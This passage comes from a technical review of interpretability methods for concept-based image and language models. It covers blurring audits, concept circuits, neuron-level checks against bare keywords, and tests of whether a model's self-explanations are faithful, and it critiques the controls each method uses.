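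This method can overstate a bypass. Even a standard concept bottleneck model, which has no bypass, showed a gap of 3.6 percentage points. Saralajew and colleagues note that this gap may partly reflect differences in how the probe and the model's label predictor learned. The larger gaps for the concept embedding model are harder to explain this way.

To find out what drives the scores, they blurred the body part each concept describes and compared the resulting drop in the score with the drop from blurring a random region or an unrelated body part. They tested the concept embedding model and a specially built local model, in which each score depends on a single 33-by-33-pixel patch.

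| Measure | Local model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after blurring the right part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Excess over a random region | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Excess over an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species predictions that changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The local model's scores range from −1 to 1 and the other model's from 0 to 1, so comparisons within each column are more informative than comparisons across columns. The concept embedding model barely distinguishes the right part from an unrelated one. Raman and colleagues found a similar result for this type of model on birds, with changes of 0.035 and 0.034. Yet blurring the right part changed nearly a fifth of the species predictions, while the concept scores a user would see barely changed.

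The local model seems to pass on average, but its scores for concepts outside the head depend much less on the part they describe. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135. When Saralajew and colleagues located the patch that produced each score, it was near the right part for 80 percent of head concepts and 18 percent of body concepts. The head identifies the species well, and every bird of a species had the same concept labels, so the encoder could use the head to predict the wings and tail. Training on labels for each photograph changed the shares to 59 percent for head concepts and 46 percent for body concepts.

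Varying the patch size also helps locate the source of the species information in the concept scores. A probe on the scores identified 72 percent of the birds when the encoder could use the whole picture, 43 percent with patches of 33 pixels and 16 percent with patches of 9. The best predictor given the human annotations for each photograph reached 37.5 percent. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the local patch. But concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8 to 90.4 and then 76.2 percent, so small patches also remove genuine evidence, such as the shape of a long wing.

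Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, directly tested the effect of backgrounds, the issue in the water-bird example. When they masked the background of bird photographs, a standard concept bottleneck model's concept accuracy fell from 90.8 to 85.3 percent and its species accuracy from 65.3 to 36.0 percent. If the model has no side channel, the entire drop in species accuracy must come from changes in its concept scores. With the usual 112 concepts, the average number of wrong concepts per photograph would rise from about 10 to 16, and graded scores can also change without affecting whether a concept counts as correct. However, the model may have failed partly because photographs without backgrounds are unusual.

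Huang and colleagues also looked at the components behind the concepts. They measured how strongly each filter, a detector that scans the picture for one pattern, correlates with each concept across the dataset, and sorted the filters into 16 groups with similar activations. If $R_i$ is the set of filters relevant to concept $i$ and $A_i$ the group most closely tied to it, concept coverage over $m$ concepts is

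$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|R_i \cap A_i|}{|R_i|}$$

On bird images, coverage was 0.41 for the standard model and 0.17 for a concept embedding model, so most of the relevant filters were outside a concept's main group. Training the standard model to keep its groups separate raised coverage to 0.44 and reduced the relative loss of species accuracy on images without a background from 45 to 42 percent.

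Of these audits, Huang and colleagues' comes closest to finding a concept's circuit inside a trained bottleneck. But it selects filters by correlation, so it would count a filter that detects water as relevant to "webbed feet" if the two usually occur together. Huang and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, and each figure comes from a single training run. Ablating the groups and measuring the concept scores would turn their method into a version of step 2.

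### Circuits for visual concepts

In ordinary image classifiers, researchers have already looked for circuits that represent concepts. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from one picture and build a separate circuit for each concept they find in it:

1. Choose the neurons whose activations on this picture rank in the top 1 percent across the dataset. Each becomes the root of a circuit.
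2. Set a root to zero and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls.
3. Connect the root to the neurons that fall a lot and that also respond to many of the same pictures.
4. Repeat from the newly connected neurons until no connection qualifies.

The neuron sensitivity score measures the fall. For a source neuron $s$ and a target $t$ in the next layer, it is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ t(x) - t(x \mid s \leftarrow 0)\big)}{\sum_{t'} \max\big(0,\ t'(x) - t'(x \mid s \leftarrow 0)\big)}$$

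The semantic flow score measures the overlap between the sets of pictures, $P_s$ and $P_t$, that activate the two neurons most:

$$\frac{|P_s \cap P_t|}{|P_s|}$$

The method keeps a connection only if it has an exceptionally high sensitivity score and an above-average semantic flow score. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones that Kwon and colleagues described as sky, flags and a clock.

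In the classifier ResNet50, setting all neurons in each picture's circuits to zero lowered the average logit over 100 pictures from 17.17 to 6.41. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 15.66, and zeroing neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The average drop across four classifiers was 8.60 for the circuits and 2.35 for random neurons.

The circuits clearly matter for the output, but the comparison somewhat overstates how much. The circuits start from neurons that are unusually active on the picture, so zeroing them removes more activity than zeroing random neurons does. A fairer control would match the neurons' activations as well as their number. The experiment also removes all the circuits together, so it does not show that the "flags" circuit carries information about flags.

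People chose that label by looking at the pictures that most activate the neurons. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such pictures often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction in activation space. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90 percent found the connections appropriate, but this measures only how convincing the circuits look. The semantic flow score can also mislead when concepts occur together. If 8 of the 10 pictures that most activate a neuron for webbed feet also strongly activate a neuron for water, the score is 0.8, and the method may join the two neurons into one circuit.

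One example comes closer to testing a label. ResNet50 had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Setting a circuit associated with soccer balls to zero raised the logit for the right breed, and so did doubling the activations of a circuit associated with the dog, which is consistent with both labels. The same method could show whether a circuit for water contributes to a concept encoder's score for "webbed feet", but Kwon and colleagues did not test bottleneck models. They also caution that a single concept may be spread over several circuits.

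### Separating a concept from its usual companion

Testing whether a network responds to webbed feet or to water requires inputs that contain one without the other. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) builds such inputs for Python code. For example, a neuron that is active on import statements may respond to the statement or only to the word "import". The study covers 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print". The network is an eight-layer sparse transformer that OpenAI released in 2025.

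To find the neurons for a concept, Wilam wrote 50 snippets for each pairing of a kind of syntax with a built-in object. A neuron belongs to the circuit for import statements if it is consistently active across the snippets, whichever object they contain. For the 58 concepts with a distinctive keyword, Wilam also wrote checker prompts, in which the keyword appears in a comment, a piece of quoted text or a variable name but the concept is absent. If $A$ is the set of neurons in the concept's circuit and $B$ the set active on the checker prompts, the concept fraction is

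$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

This is the share of the circuit that responds to the concept but not to the bare word.

In layer 5, the circuits for six simple statements, including "import" and "break", have 16 strongly active neurons in total, and 10 of them (62.5 percent) respond only to the circuit's concept. This is the highest fraction in the study's abstract. With the lowest activation threshold, it falls to 30.4 percent. For built-in objects, none of the 36 strongly active neurons respond only to the concept, so a label such as "understands print" would be too strong.

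Wilam did no ablations, so some of the neurons may not affect the model's predictions. The measurements also cover only the last token of each snippet, where a neuron could react to some other difference between the two kinds of prompt. Wilam describes the 1,276 pairings as the full set of combinations, but $43 \times 63$ is 2,709, so it is unclear how many contexts each circuit covers.

The same design would work for the water bird. The checker inputs for "webbed feet" would be photographs of ducks on grass and sparrows beside a pond. Patching the units that respond only to ducks would provide the causal test that CSP-Atlas lacks.

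### Reasons in a model's own words

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences without having used the reasons it gives. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare such self-explanations with the model's activations. A second language model first extracts the $p$ concepts that the explanation mentions. An interpretability method then gives each concept $c_i$ a score $I_\Gamma(c_i)$ within a chosen part of the network, the circuit $\Gamma$. The explanation's faithfulness is the share of concepts with a positive score:

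$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[I_\Gamma(c_i) > 0\big]$$

Bhan and colleagues test models' explanations of their answers to two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model may answer "Sweden" and explain that the director is Ingmar Bergman. To check the explanation, the researchers have the model translate its own activations into text, then search that text for Bergman's name. When the answer was right, the text mentioned the person or thing given in the explanation 48.4 percent of the time for the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion weights) and 68.8 percent for the largest (27 billion).

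If the name is missing, the model may have gone directly from the film to the country, or the translation may have failed to reveal the name. Finding the name doesn't prove that the model used it, because this version of the method works like a probe.

For classifying news articles and legal texts, they used an intervention instead. They subtracted a concept's direction from the activations with increasing strength $\lambda$ and fitted a straight line to the probability of the model's answer:

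$$p(\lambda) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda$$

The concept's score is the slope $\beta_1$, or zero if the slope is not statistically significant. As published, the formula gives a positive slope when removing the concept makes the answer more likely, so its sign presumably needs to be reversed. For correctly classified news articles, average faithfulness was 54.6 percent for the smallest Gemma model, 96.0 percent for the middle one and 74.0 percent for the largest.

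These scores are hard to interpret because the main results include no comparison with subtracting a random direction. This control mattered in the medical triage test of Steerling-8B, where random changes also altered many answers.

NeuroFaith does not search for a circuit. For the two-step questions, Bhan and colleagues took the location from earlier research. For classification, they used the final token's residual stream in the layers where a linear probe could detect the concept. Shrinking the circuit to a single location changed faithfulness on the two-step questions by only about 10 percent. They interpret this as robustness, but it also makes the score a poor test of whether the circuit is the right one. They suggest combining the method with circuit discovery in future work.

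Combining circuits with concept labels would require separate tests of whether a component represents a concept and whether it affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives each attention head a score for both. The patching score is the change in the right answer's probability after patching the head. The similarity score shows whether the head's outputs are similar for prompts that involve the same concept, such as antonyms, even when their formats differ. A head with a high similarity score would be a good candidate for a concept label, and its patching score would show whether it affects the answer.

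### False passes and false alarms

Weak specificity can make a wrong explanation pass the combined test or a right one fail it. Suppose a researcher ablates the proposed circuit for "webbed feet" and the score falls, as predicted. If ablating the circuit for "long bill" lowers the score just as much, the result shows only that the encoder was damaged. Li and Subramani's circuits made of heads and MLP blocks often had this problem.

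The false alarm occurs when the concepts "webbed feet" and "water" share early components, such as edge detectors. Ablating the circuit for "water" then also lowers the score for "webbed feet", even if later layers separate the two. Changing the picture instead of the components helps because it leaves the shared detectors intact. Random control components should also come from the same layers as the circuit and have similar activations, which the random neurons in *Granular Concept Circuits* did not necessarily have.

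Backup components make a dependence look weaker than it is. Suppose the encoder has two units for water and computes

$$c_1 = 0.3a + 0.7\max(w_1, w_2)$$

Removing either water unit alone leaves the score at 1, so the label "webbed feet" seems to pass, but removing both lowers the score to 0.3. If the score were instead $\max(a_1, a_2)$, where both units detect feet, removing one unit would have no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the score ignores feet. A backup can mask a bypass in the same way. The researcher can check for this by patching several components together or by editing the picture. Taking the water out of the picture switches off both water units at once. If the edited picture and the patched components give different results, a backup is one likely reason.

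Both kinds of change can put the network in an unnatural state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patched activation may be incompatible with the rest of the run. If a researcher sets the water unit to 0 while other units still register waves and reflections, a score might change even if it does not normally depend on water, or stay the same even if it does.

Covering part of a picture has similar side effects. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, masking the relevant parts of a bird raised several of the concept logits that it should have lowered. The labels may be wrong, or the mask itself may have looked like a feature. Such effects can be large. In the bird audit, blurring the named part lowered the local model's scores by 0.437, but blurring an unrelated part lowered them by about 0.28. Without that control, a researcher would have attributed the whole drop to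 the named part.

Real photographs with unusual combinations, such as ducks on grass, avoid artificial states, but they are rare and also differ in other ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends looking for agreement between several interventions. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the effects should carry over to new examples. For "webbed feet", patching in the feet units from another duck should restore the score, ablating them should remove it, and both results should hold for ducks away from water.
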